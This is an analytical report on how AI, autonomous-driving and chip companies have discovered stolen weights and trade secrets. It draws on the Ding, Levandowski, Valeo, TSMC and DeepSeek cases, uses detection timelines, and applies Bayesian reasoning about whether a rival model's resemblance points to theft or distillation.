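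When several groups have worked on one theft, each may keep a copy, and one group's promise to delete the files does not bind the others. A group may also disappear. Lapsus$ announced in July 2026 that it was disbanding, after five years in which its victims included Microsoft, Samsung and Uber, according to Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026). Victims cannot learn from the announcement where their files are now. Even an honest deletion might come too late to protect algorithmic secrets, because anyone who has read a description of a training method can remember it.

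More victims may have come to see this. Coveware's *Mass data exfiltration campaigns lose their edge in Q4 2025* reports that when CL0P began to extort companies over stolen data alone, in early 2021, victims doubted they could work out what had been taken, and many considered payment the practical choice. Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, now finds these campaigns less effective. Criminals are still running them, since the campaigns made up the same share of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 as in 2024. If owners stop paying, a criminal with stolen weights has more reason to look for another buyer and might never contact the developer.

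### When no demand comes

Some thieves lose money by revealing themselves. The criminals whom Fireworks AI blamed for its breaches resell access to models, and they can do this only until the victim notices and cancels the keys. A state that wants a model for its own use has even less reason to contact the developer.

In 2025, Mandiant recorded no extortion in 60% of the data thefts it found. The true proportion is probably higher, because thefts followed by a demand nearly always come to light, while many others never do.

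The lack of a ransom demand is therefore only weak evidence that a developer's secrets are safe after a suspected break-in. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody copied its weights, and that 60% of thieves would send no demand. If months pass without a demand, the chance falls only to about 6%. If the most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, the chance should barely fall.

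## Insiders exposed by tips, new employers and prosecutors

An employee who copies secrets to get ahead in a new job has no reason to send the old employer a demand, but it is hard to profit from the secrets without telling anyone. To convince investors or interviewers, the employee has to describe what they can do, and sometimes reveals where they learned it. If one of those people tells the old employer, it learns the employee's name, which a leaked file usually doesn't reveal.

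The best-documented case in AI is Linwei Ding's. Ding was a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, and his trial in January 2026 showed in detail what Google's monitoring had recorded, what it had missed and how much one tip had helped.

### How Ding copied the files

Ding worked on the software that runs the data centres where Google trains AI models. His job gave him access to designs for Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and for the systems that link thousands of chips into one supercomputer. These designs are algorithmic secrets, and nobody accused him of taking model weights.

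According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding uploaded confidential material to a personal Google account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Prosecutors at first counted more than 500 files. According to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, they later counted 1,255, totaling about 14,000 pages, and said that 105 of the files contained trade secrets.

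Pasting the documents' contents into Apple Notes helped him avoid detection. Google's software for spotting suspicious uploads relied partly on details attached to a document, such as identifiers for its authors and the internal folder it came from. Pasting removed those details, a member of Google's security team testified, as The Wire China reported. Google also had many other transfers to check, since it recorded six million upload and download events a day.

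Ding spent long periods in China without Google noticing. Another employee scanned his badge at the office door to make it look as if he was at work. Google had an alert for when a person's badge is scanned in one place and their login comes from another, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch.

### A false statement and a closed case

Google's own monitoring caught Ding before any outsider reported him, but detected only a small part of what he took. On about 2 December 2023 he uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

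An investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. After he signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything confidential, the investigator closed the case.

Nearly all of this was false. Ding was speaking from China, where he had pitched his own company to investors two weeks earlier, and the hundreds of files from 2022 and 2023 were still in his first account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement.

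The investigator already had Ding's name and could have searched his earlier uploads, as Google did three weeks later. Ding resigned on 26 December, 18 days after denying that he planned to leave, which gave the company another reason to look. Two days later he tried to open a series of internal documents, including some he had no permission to see, but neither the resignation nor these attempts set off an alarm.

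### What the tip added

Late on 28 December, or on 29 December according to prosecutors, Google learned from an outside source that Ding had presented himself as chief executive of a startup called Zhisuan at an event in Beijing on 24 November. The event was run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that trains and invests in founders. On one of his slides, Ding promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Nobody has said publicly who told Google.

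Google suspended Ding's access about an hour later. It searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Its investigators also found security footage of the colleague scanning Ding's badge. On the morning of the 29th, Ding entered the building with a guest badge. He deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop half an hour before Google locked it remotely, but Google still had logs of the uploads.

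The theft went undiscovered for 587 days after the first upload, about three times the 194-day average that IBM found for breaches by malicious insiders. Ding made his pitch on day 552. Google heard about it 35 days later, and confirming the theft took about a day.

Google had already recorded Ding's uploads, but before the tip it had no reason to single them out. At six million events a day, it would have recorded about two billion uploads and downloads between May 2022 and May 2023. If each of Ding's 1,255 documents counted as one event, they made up about one in 1.7 million. After the tip, Google knew whose events to read. The 160,000 or more people with access to its internal documents averaged about 13,000 events each, which an investigator can search in a day.

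The tip also made Ding's explanation for the 66 files hard to believe. An engineer who saves notes about his own work may be preparing for a performance review, but probably not if he is also raising money to rebuild his employer's technology.

Several outsiders had known some of the facts for months. Ding and a business partner met Chinese investment firms in April 2023 with a presentation that described his work at Google. In August, a MiraclePlus executive watched a video in which, according to prosecutors, Ding presented Google's technology as his own. These outsiders may not have known that he still worked at Google or had copied anything, and they had little to gain from asking.

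A reference check nearly put MiraclePlus in contact with Google. Ding gave as a reference a Google vice president he had never met. Prosecutors said the email address he provided belonged to an account he had set up himself, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the planned call. If MiraclePlus had looked up the vice president's real address, Google might have heard about Zhisuan four months earlier.

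The timing of the tip also mattered. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched Ding's home the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, so he would probably have been beyond the FBI's reach if the tip had come ten days later.

### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised the number of trade-secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after about three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

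On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

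On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports the same details, except that it puts the fine at $25,000.

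The public still doesn't know whether anyone else obtained the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files, or even opened them after uploading them. They relied on timing, arguing that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

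The jury could convict Ding without deciding whether he passed the secrets on, because taking them with the required intent is itself a crime. For Google, though, that may be the most important question in the case. The defence's answer leaves open the possibility that Ding passed on what he knew without sending any files. In August 2022 his business partner asked him to tell colleagues about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job.

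Ding was also easy to catch this way. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding advertised his Google experience on stage under his own name, and MiraclePlus published a summary the next day. An employee who quietly joined an established company and used the same designs there would have given outsiders much less to report.

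### Two cases that began with internal monitoring

In the two other recent cases, the company's own systems raised the first alarm and no outsider is known to have helped.

In the first case, in August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had helped develop and train its Grok models. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, resigned three days later, and on 1 August signed a certificate that he had returned everything. He had allegedly renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. xAI found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. This was 17 days after Li copied the files and eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI.

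xAI had much more trouble finding out what happened to the files. By its account, Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and agreed to let experts copy his devices and accounts. But he had changed the password of the most important account on the day xAI confronted him, and he later said he couldn't remember the new one. xAI also found accounts that he had not mentioned. These are one side's claims, although a court did issue a temporary order against Li after finding that xAI was likely to succeed, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

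In the second case, prosecutors in February 2026 charged two sisters who had worked at Google, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked at another technology company. The case is only loosely about AI, because the Google secrets concern the Tensor processor in Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026), and not the TPUs in Google's data centres.

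Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. They say Google's security systems detected this and the company cut off her access in August 2023. They also say she signed a statement that she had shared nothing outside Google.

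Over the following months, she and Khosravi allegedly photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information belonging to Google and Khosravi's employer. The night before they flew to Iran that December, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen, which were opened on one of her devices while the couple were there. Photographing a screen with a phone leaves no record in the employer's transfer logs. The three defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

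| Material | Copying began | First signal | Delay before the owner knew | From discovery to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads of 2022 and 2023 | 21 May 2022 | Outside tip | 587 days | 67 days, to an indictment |
| Ding's 66 later files | About 2 December 2023 | Google's monitoring | About 6 days at most | Part of the same case |
| Li's files from xAI | 25 July 2025 | xAI's log review | 17 days | 17 days, to a lawsuit |
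| Google phone-chip files | No public date | Google's monitoring | Unknown | About two and a half years, to an indictment |

The delays are much shorter where monitoring worked, but the table, like Mandiant's figures, leaves out thefts that nobody noticed. In all three cases the company had the employee sign a statement that they had not kept or had not shared anything. Ding's statement was false, and xAI and the prosecutors say the other two were as well. Such a statement may help in court later, but a developer that ends its investigation because of one is relying on the suspect's word.

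### What a new employer can see

A new employer is well placed to notice a theft. Prosecutors say copies of Google's phone-chip secrets ended up on the work devices of Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali at two other companies. Either company could in principle have found the files and told Google.

A new employer would have had mixed motives for reporting the files. Doing so promptly would help show that it had not wanted them, but would also tell a competitor that it had them. Nobody has reported that a new employer raised the alarm in any of these cases.

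Hiring a competitor's employees is weak evidence of stealing its secrets. A month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had moved there at about the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because these moves showed no misconduct by OpenAI. In June she dismissed an amended version, this time without permission to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Lin considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring.

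An engineer can discuss earlier work at length with a rival without the former employer finding out or having grounds to sue the rival. If several employees leave for the same company, the developer has reason to check their recent downloads, but the departures alone don't show that anyone took anything.

### What an indictment tells the victim

An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in private. A company seldom first learns of a theft from an indictment, because it has usually reported the theft itself. Google reported the theft in Ding's case, and it told TechSpot that it had also referred the phone-chip case to the authorities.

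A court can seal an indictment, which keeps it from the public so that suspects don't flee or destroy evidence before their arrest. Sealing added only a day in each of Google's cases. The grand jury indicted Ding on 5 March 2024, and the court unsealed the charges the next day. In the phone-chip case, the dates were 18 and 19 February 2026. Most of the delay in both cases came earlier, while the FBI investigated. A seal can last much longer when the suspect is abroad.

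A victim that already knows of a theft can still learn a good deal about it from an investigation. The FBI can search private accounts and homes with a warrant, while xAI depended on Li to hand over his passwords. Agents searched Ding's two accounts on 13 January 2024, 15 days after the tip, and found more than 500 confidential files in the first. The files were in a Google account, but investigators still used a warrant to read them. The trial also revealed Ding's messages with business partners, which Google's logs would not have contained.

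Criminal charges are an unreliable record of what a thief took, because prosecutors choose the items they expect to prove and may leave out much of the rest. Prosecutors can also be wrong about where the material was going. A developer that read the 2025 charges against Ding might have concluded that he had stolen its secrets for the Chinese state. A judge later found too little evidence for that, though the finding doesn't rule it out.

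Other companies can learn from an indictment that a theft may affect them. The indictment against Ding covered specifications for graphics chips that Google had bought from another company, as well as designs for TPUs, which Google rents to AI developers including Anthropic. Unless Google had told its suppliers and customers privately, they may have first learned of the theft from the indictment, 68 days after Google discovered it. The published descriptions are short and general to avoid revealing the secrets, so a supplier might have had to ask Google whether its documents were taken.

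The phone-chip indictment involves secrets from Khosravi's employer, which prosecutors call only "Company 2". That company almost certainly knew about the alleged theft before the charges became public, because prosecutors must prove that the owner of a trade secret took reasonable steps to protect it, which is hard to do without the owner's help. Prosecutors also say that the defendants gave false statements to "victim technology companies", so at least one company besides Google had apparently questioned them already.

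Sanctions can spread news of a theft to investors and business partners. On 19 October 2026, almost three years after Google had locked Ding out, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities over the Google theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

Other developers can use such documents much sooner. From March 2024, anyone could read how Ding had moved Google's designs through Apple Notes and PDFs. A developer whose staff use the same program could search its own logs for employees who had exported notes in bulk, instead of waiting for an outsider to recognise one of them at a public event.

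## How thefts in autonomous driving and chips came to light

Ding's trial is the fullest public record of how an AI company discovered a theft, but makers of self-driving cars and chips have been in court over stolen secrets far more often. Like AI developers, they keep designs and code in digital files and compete for engineers who know them. But they make physical products with the help of other companies, and in two well-known cases this arrangement accidentally showed the owner of the secrets what a competitor was doing.

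### Waymo and Uber

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, designs its own lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In the summer of 2015, Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, told a colleague that Uber would be interested in buying the lidar team. *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017), an order by the federal judge William Alsup, describes what happened next.

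On 3 December 2015, Levandowski searched Waymo's internal network for instructions on logging in to the server that held its hardware designs. On 11 December he installed the software he needed and downloaded more than 14,000 files totalling 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes on lidar. On 14 December he connected a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours. The US Department of Justice later alleged that he moved the files to his personal laptop that day. He wiped the work laptop on 18 December. In January he copied six more documents and told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at a new company. He resigned without notice on the 27th.

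Waymo did not know about the downloads when Levandowski left. Public events made it suspicious. His new company, Otto, launched in May 2016, other Waymo employees left to join it, and in August Uber bought it for about $680 million, although it had few assets and no product to sell. Waymo looked into the departures that summer. Around October, a Google forensic engineer found the main download, about ten months after it happened. He also found that two other employees who had moved to Otto had exported a total of eight documents. One of the two later swore that he had needed them for his job at Waymo and had kept no copies.

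The famous email came after this search. On 13 December 2016, 368 days after the download, staff at Gorilla Circuits, which supplied parts for Waymo's lidar, mistakenly included a Waymo employee on an internal email with the subject line "OTTO FILES". The attached drawings showed a circuit board for Uber that Waymo thought closely resembled the one in its own latest lidar.

Waymo already knew that Levandowski had taken its designs when it received the email, which suggested that Uber was using them. People often say, incorrectly, that the email led Waymo to the downloads.

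Waymo then looked for confirmation in public records. On 3 February 2017 it asked Nevada authorities for Otto's filings about its vehicles, and six days later it received one describing an "in-house custom built" lidar with 64 lasers. Waymo's *First Amended Complaint* (2017) calls this "the final piece of the puzzle". Waymo sued on 23 February, 440 days after the download. Waymo later said the filing described a lidar called Spider, and Uber did not dispute this. Uber had abandoned Spider for a different design in October 2016, so the filing was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

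Others could have noticed the theft much earlier. By March 2016, before buying Otto, Uber had hired a forensic firm to examine Levandowski's files and devices. Alsup found that Uber probably knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had Waymo's files. According to Waymo, Otto tried to order similar lidar parts from one of Waymo's suppliers in mid-2016. A supplier can hardly warn one customer about another, because it usually owes confidentiality to both. Waymo saw the circuit board only because someone at Gorilla Circuits made a mistake.

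Proving that Uber had used the designs was much harder than proving that Levandowski had taken them. Waymo at first claimed 121 trade secrets. In May 2017 Alsup ruled that some did not qualify and found that Waymo had traced few of them into Uber's technology. By January 2018 only eight remained in the case, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018).

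That order also describes how slowly evidence came out, even though a court was demanding it. In September 2017, seven months into the lawsuit, Uber reported finding about 15,000 emails and 85 gigabytes of other documents that had belonged to Levandowski. In November, federal prosecutors told the judge about a former Uber employee who had accused the company of corporate espionage in a 37-page letter. Uber had received the letter in May, but nobody had mentioned it in the case.

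The companies settled in February 2018, days after the trial began. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, received Uber shares worth $245 million, Gizmodo reported. Uber maintained that Waymo's secrets had never reached its servers or products. Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported in *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

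### Valeo and Nvidia

Valeo, a French maker of car parts, discovered a theft during a video call. Its German subsidiary and Nvidia were both working on a parking system for Mercedes-Benz, for which Valeo supplied ultrasonic sensors and Nvidia wrote the software. Mohammad Moniruzzaman, a Valeo engineer, moved to Nvidia in 2021 and kept working on the same project.

On 8 March 2022 Moniruzzaman joined a call between the two companies and presented some slides. When he minimised them while still sharing his screen, a window of source code appeared. According to Valeo's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2023), its engineers on the call recognised the code as their own, and one took a screenshot. The file path included a folder named "ValeoDocs", and highlighting in the code showed that Moniruzzaman had searched for a variable Valeo used.

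Valeo then searched its records and found that he had copied the code on 13 April 2021, 329 days before the call, while he still worked there. He had packed more than 27,000 files, about 6 gigabytes, into one archive. Valeo's systems blocked employees from sharing files on its shared drive with outsiders, but only warned them when the files were on their own drives. Moniruzzaman put the archive on his own drive, gave his private email account access, downloaded it and removed the access 17 minutes later. He later signed a checklist confirming that he had returned all of Valeo's data.

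Valeo does not seem to have told Nvidia straight away. German police searched Moniruzzaman's home on 19 May 2022, 72 days after the call. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that, according to Nvidia's lawyers, the company had known nothing about the incident until that month. Yet four other Nvidia employees on the call could have seen the code. They may not have realised whose it was, because only people who had worked with Valeo's code were likely to recognise it.

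In September 2023 a German court convicted Moniruzzaman and ordered him to pay €14,400, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA sued for stealing trade secrets after screensharing blunder*. *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes two earlier German lawsuits by Valeo against his new employer, Nvidia. In the first, the court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia possessed its secrets. In the second, Valeo withdrew its allegations after a neutral expert submitted a report.

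In the American lawsuit, Nvidia did not dispute that Moniruzzaman had taken the code and had access to it while working there, but said it had removed everything he added to its software. Valeo replied that the removal was incomplete, and that Nvidia's parking software had improved suspiciously fast between March and June 2023. In August 2025 the judge left most of these questions to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025) reports that the companies settled that December, a month before the trial was due, on undisclosed terms. As a result, no court decided whether Nvidia's software contained Valeo's work.

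### Apple and TSMC

Apple discovered, without help from a supplier or competitor, three thefts from its since-abandoned car project. In April 2018 an engineer, Xiaolang Zhang, returned from leave and told his supervisor he was resigning to work for a Chinese electric car maker. The supervisor found him evasive and called the security team, which found a surge in his network activity over the previous days and camera footage of him leaving the building on a Saturday night with a box of equipment. FBI agents arrested him at an airport that July, and he pleaded guilty in 2022.

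Weibao Wang left the same project in April 2018, months after accepting a job with another self-driving company. Prosecutors say Apple reviewed its access logs in May and found that he had opened large amounts of confidential material in his last days at the company. Agents searched his home in June, and he flew to China that night. In the third case, a colleague saw Jizhong Chen taking photographs in the project's workspace in January 2019 and reported him. Apple then found more than 2,000 confidential files on his personal devices, according to the FBI.

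TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, also caught a theft itself, but much more slowly. The stolen documents included details of its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. 凤凰网科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) reports that Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. From mid-2023 he met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes and had them log in to TSMC's systems remotely. They photographed the screen with a phone and obtained more than ten confidential documents.

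The photographs would not have appeared in TSMC's transfer logs, but opening a document remotely can leave a record. TSMC said in August 2025 that it had found unauthorised activity during routine monitoring. If the copying began in mid-2023, it went undiscovered for about two years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeals on 30 July 2026. Chen Li-ming received ten years in prison, and three other engineers received between two and six.

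Tokyo Electron, like Gorilla Circuits, is a shared supplier. It sells equipment to both TSMC and TSMC's competitors. In this case, though, the thief worked for the supplier. *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports that one of Tokyo Electron's employees later admitted destroying evidence and received a suspended sentence.

In another TSMC case, it is unclear whether the first signal came from inside or outside the company. In July 2026, prosecutors charged a former deputy manager with copying 21 documents for a planned business in China. *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026) reports that TSMC discovered the copying through an internal investigation and recovered all the documents. But *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors said the case grew out of an inquiry into a suspected spy network linked to China's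 military. TSMC may have found the copying first and dealt with it privately, or it may have started looking because investigators asked about the manager.

### Micron and Samsung

Micron, an American maker of memory chips, lost manufacturing secrets when engineers left its Taiwanese subsidiary for the chipmaker UMC in 2015 and 2016. UMC was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. The theft had come to light by February 2017, when Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, but it is less clear what first exposed it. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020, paid a $60 million fine, and settled with Micron in 2021. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

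US prosecutors also alleged that Micron's technology appeared in patent applications by UMC and Jinhua. A patent application is an unusual outside signal because the company using the stolen idea describes it in a public document. The signal comes late, since patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing.

A Korean case shows how long a theft can take to reach court if the thief avoids computers. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor founded in 2016. They said a Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand before he joined CXMT. The investigation appears to have grown out of an earlier case against another former Samsung employee. Samsung may have suspected something long before the charges, but a search of its transfer logs would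 not have revealed a handwritten copy.

### How long discovery took

| Case | First known copying | First signal | Who noticed | Delay before the owner knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Levandowski | 11 December 2015 | Employees leaving for Otto | Waymo | About 10 months |
| Valeo, Moniruzzaman | 13 April 2021 | Code on a shared screen | Valeo's engineers on the call | 329 days |
| Apple, Zhang | April 2018 | Evasive answers on resigning | His supervisor | Days |
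| Apple, Wang | April 2018 or earlier | Review of access logs | Apple | About a month for the last files |
| Apple, Jizhong Chen | Between June 2018 and January 2019 | Photography in the workspace | A colleague | At most about 7 months |
| TSMC, 2-nanometre process | Mid-2023 | Unauthorised activity in its systems | TSMC | About 2 years |
| Micron, UMC | 2015 or 2016 | Unclear | Unclear | At most about a year and a half |
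| Samsung, CXMT | About 2016 | Probably a related investigation | Probably prosecutors | Unknown; about 9 years to charges |

Valeo is the only company that clearly learned of a theft by accident from a company it worked with. Waymo received the misdirected email after it had found the downloads. The two cases show that a shared supplier or customer can expose a theft, but they don't show how often this happens.

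The evidence of copying was usually in the owner's records before anyone had reason to look for it. Waymo and Valeo could reconstruct downloads from the previous year because they still had the records. If they had kept logs for only 90 days, Waymo would have had suspicious departures and a circuit board that resembled its own, but little proof that Levandowski had taken anything. Valeo would have had a screenshot showing one file, but might not have learned that its former employee had taken the whole repository.

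Both companies also had an earlier chance to discover the copying, when the employee left. Levandowski resigned 47 days after his main download, and a check of his recent activity would probably have found it. Apple ran such a check on Zhang within days. Moniruzzaman left Valeo 140 days after copying the code, so a check of his last three months would have missed it.

All of the cases in the table reached a court, so it omits thefts that the owner settled quietly or never discovered. The thieves may also have been unusually careless. Moniruzzaman kept Valeo's name on the folder and worked on a project where he had to meet his former colleagues. If he had rewritten the code in his own style, or joined a company that did no business with Valeo, Valeo might still not know about the theft.

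### Why stolen weights would be harder to notice

A company that copies a circuit board usually has to send the drawings to a manufacturer. Waymo bought its lidar parts from many suppliers so that none would understand the whole system, but this also gave more outsiders a chance to see a copied part. A company that steals model weights can run them on its own computers and sell access through a website or programming interface. Its customers see only the answers, and it doesn't need to show drawings to a supplier or code to a partner.

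AI developers share suppliers, including cloud companies, but a cloud company has little reason to inspect the weights a customer stores with it, and may be unable to if the customer has encrypted them. An accident on a video call is also less likely to reveal a stolen model, because nobody could recognise a model from a screenful of its weights the way Valeo's engineers recognised their code at a glance.

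Algorithmic secrets are closer to what Waymo and Valeo lost. Training code can appear on a shared screen. A data-labelling company working for two developers might notice that both sent it the same unusual instructions, but like Gorilla Circuits, it would normally have to keep that confidential.

The size of the weights partly makes up for this, because a larger copy is easier for the developer itself to spot. Levandowski took 9.7 gigabytes and Moniruzzaman about 6. A one-terabyte model is at least 100 times larger than either.

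## When a rival's model looks suspiciously similar

A company that sells access to a stolen model can hide the weights and the machines they run on, but its customers can still see the model's answers. If a rival's new model solves the same problems as a developer's own, phrases things the same way and makes the same odd mistakes, the developer may suspect theft, though most of the other possible explanations don't involve a break-in.

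### What makes two models alike

| Cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The same strengths, gaps and odd errors in every subject, and the same internal layout | A different design, or much weaker results in some subjects |
| Stolen methods | Similar efficiency or the same unpublished design feature, but different wording and errors | Records showing that the rival had the idea first |
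| Distillation | Similar answers on the tasks the rival asked about, weaker results elsewhere, and heavy traffic in the developer's logs | A resemblance to a model that no outsider could query |
| Forwarded requests | Near-identical answers from the rival's online service, but not from any weights it publishes | A resemblance that continues after the developer blocks the accounts |
| Hired staff | Similar methods, some months after people change jobs | No movement of staff between the companies |
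| Shared public data | The same facts and errors, which other companies' models also have | Errors that no third model makes |
| Training text containing the first model's outputs | The first model's stock phrases, refusals or name | A close match on subjects that people seldom post about |
| Independent work | Similar scores, reached by methods in published research | Shared details that are arbitrary |

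Several of these causes can operate at once, and some look the same from outside. An engineer who changes jobs may bring general skill, which is legal, or a secret method, which usually isn't, and the resulting model could be identical either way.

A thief can also run the stolen weights on its own machines, collect millions of answers and train a different model on them. The model it released would look like a product of ordinary distillation, but the developer's logs would contain no matching traffic. Missing traffic is therefore a reason to look harder for a theft, although the rival could also have bought the answers from a reseller or found them online.

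A resemblance is most telling when it involves something the developer never released. Nobody can distil a model they cannot query, so a rival that matches the peculiarities of an unreleased model probably got them from inside the developer's company or from one of its suppliers.

### How much a resemblance proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a resemblance should change the developer's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

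The prior odds are the odds of theft before anyone examined the rival's model. The likelihood ratio is the share of thefts in which the resemblance appears, divided by the share of innocent cases in which it appears. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds of theft given the resemblance.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a particular rival has its weights at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. Suppose also that the similarity it has noticed appears in 90% of thefts and 20% of innocent cases, which makes the likelihood ratio 4.5. The posterior odds are then about 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%. (All these figures are invented.)

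Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such rivals, 20 have the weights, and 18 of those show the similarity. So do 196 of the 980 without them. So 18 of the 214 similar models are stolen.

"Innocent" here means only that the rival did not steal the weights. If 200 of the 980 had distilled the developer's model, and 140 of those showed the similarity, distillers would make up 65% of the similar models. Another 56 of the similar models, about 26%, would come from rivals that had neither stolen nor distilled anything. Similarity can therefore be good evidence of distillation even when it is poor evidence of stolen weights.

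To raise the probability of theft from 2% to 50%, the developer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49. For example, a trait found in 90% of thefts would have to appear in fewer than 2% of innocent cases. Several ordinary similarities together are weaker evidence than they seem, because two models that learned from the same web pages will share facts, phrases and mistakes at once. If a similarity appears in 20% of innocent cases, a developer that compares its model with 30 others should expect about six to show it even if nobody stole anything.

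Other evidence can matter more than the resemblance. If the developer already knew of a break-in and put the chance of theft at 30%, the same similarity would raise that estimate to about 66%.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download its weights. Later that month OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details.

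Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024, before R1 was public, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data out of OpenAI's programming interface. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and main cloud supplier at the time, told OpenAI. This outside signal came from a supplier watching traffic, not from anyone comparing models.

Neither company published the accounts, the number of requests or the reasons for linking them to DeepSeek. Outsiders could see only that R1 was very good and that its predecessor, V3, sometimes called itself ChatGPT. V3's reported cost of $5.6 million also seemed suspiciously low, but it was never much evidence of copying. According to The Next Web, the US advisory of September 2026 objected that this figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, but DeepSeek had said from the start that it covered only the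 final training run.

DeepSeek gave its own account in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1. The company wrote that it had trained V3's underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such answers in the last phase of that training, and it told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. By its account, R1 improved by attempting problems whose answers software could check, and training reinforced the successful attempts.

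This is plausible because other researchers soon got similar gains from the same method on smaller models, and because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, which made it hard to copy. But DeepSeek's denials did not rule out using OpenAI's answers at other stages, such as teaching the model to hold a conversation.

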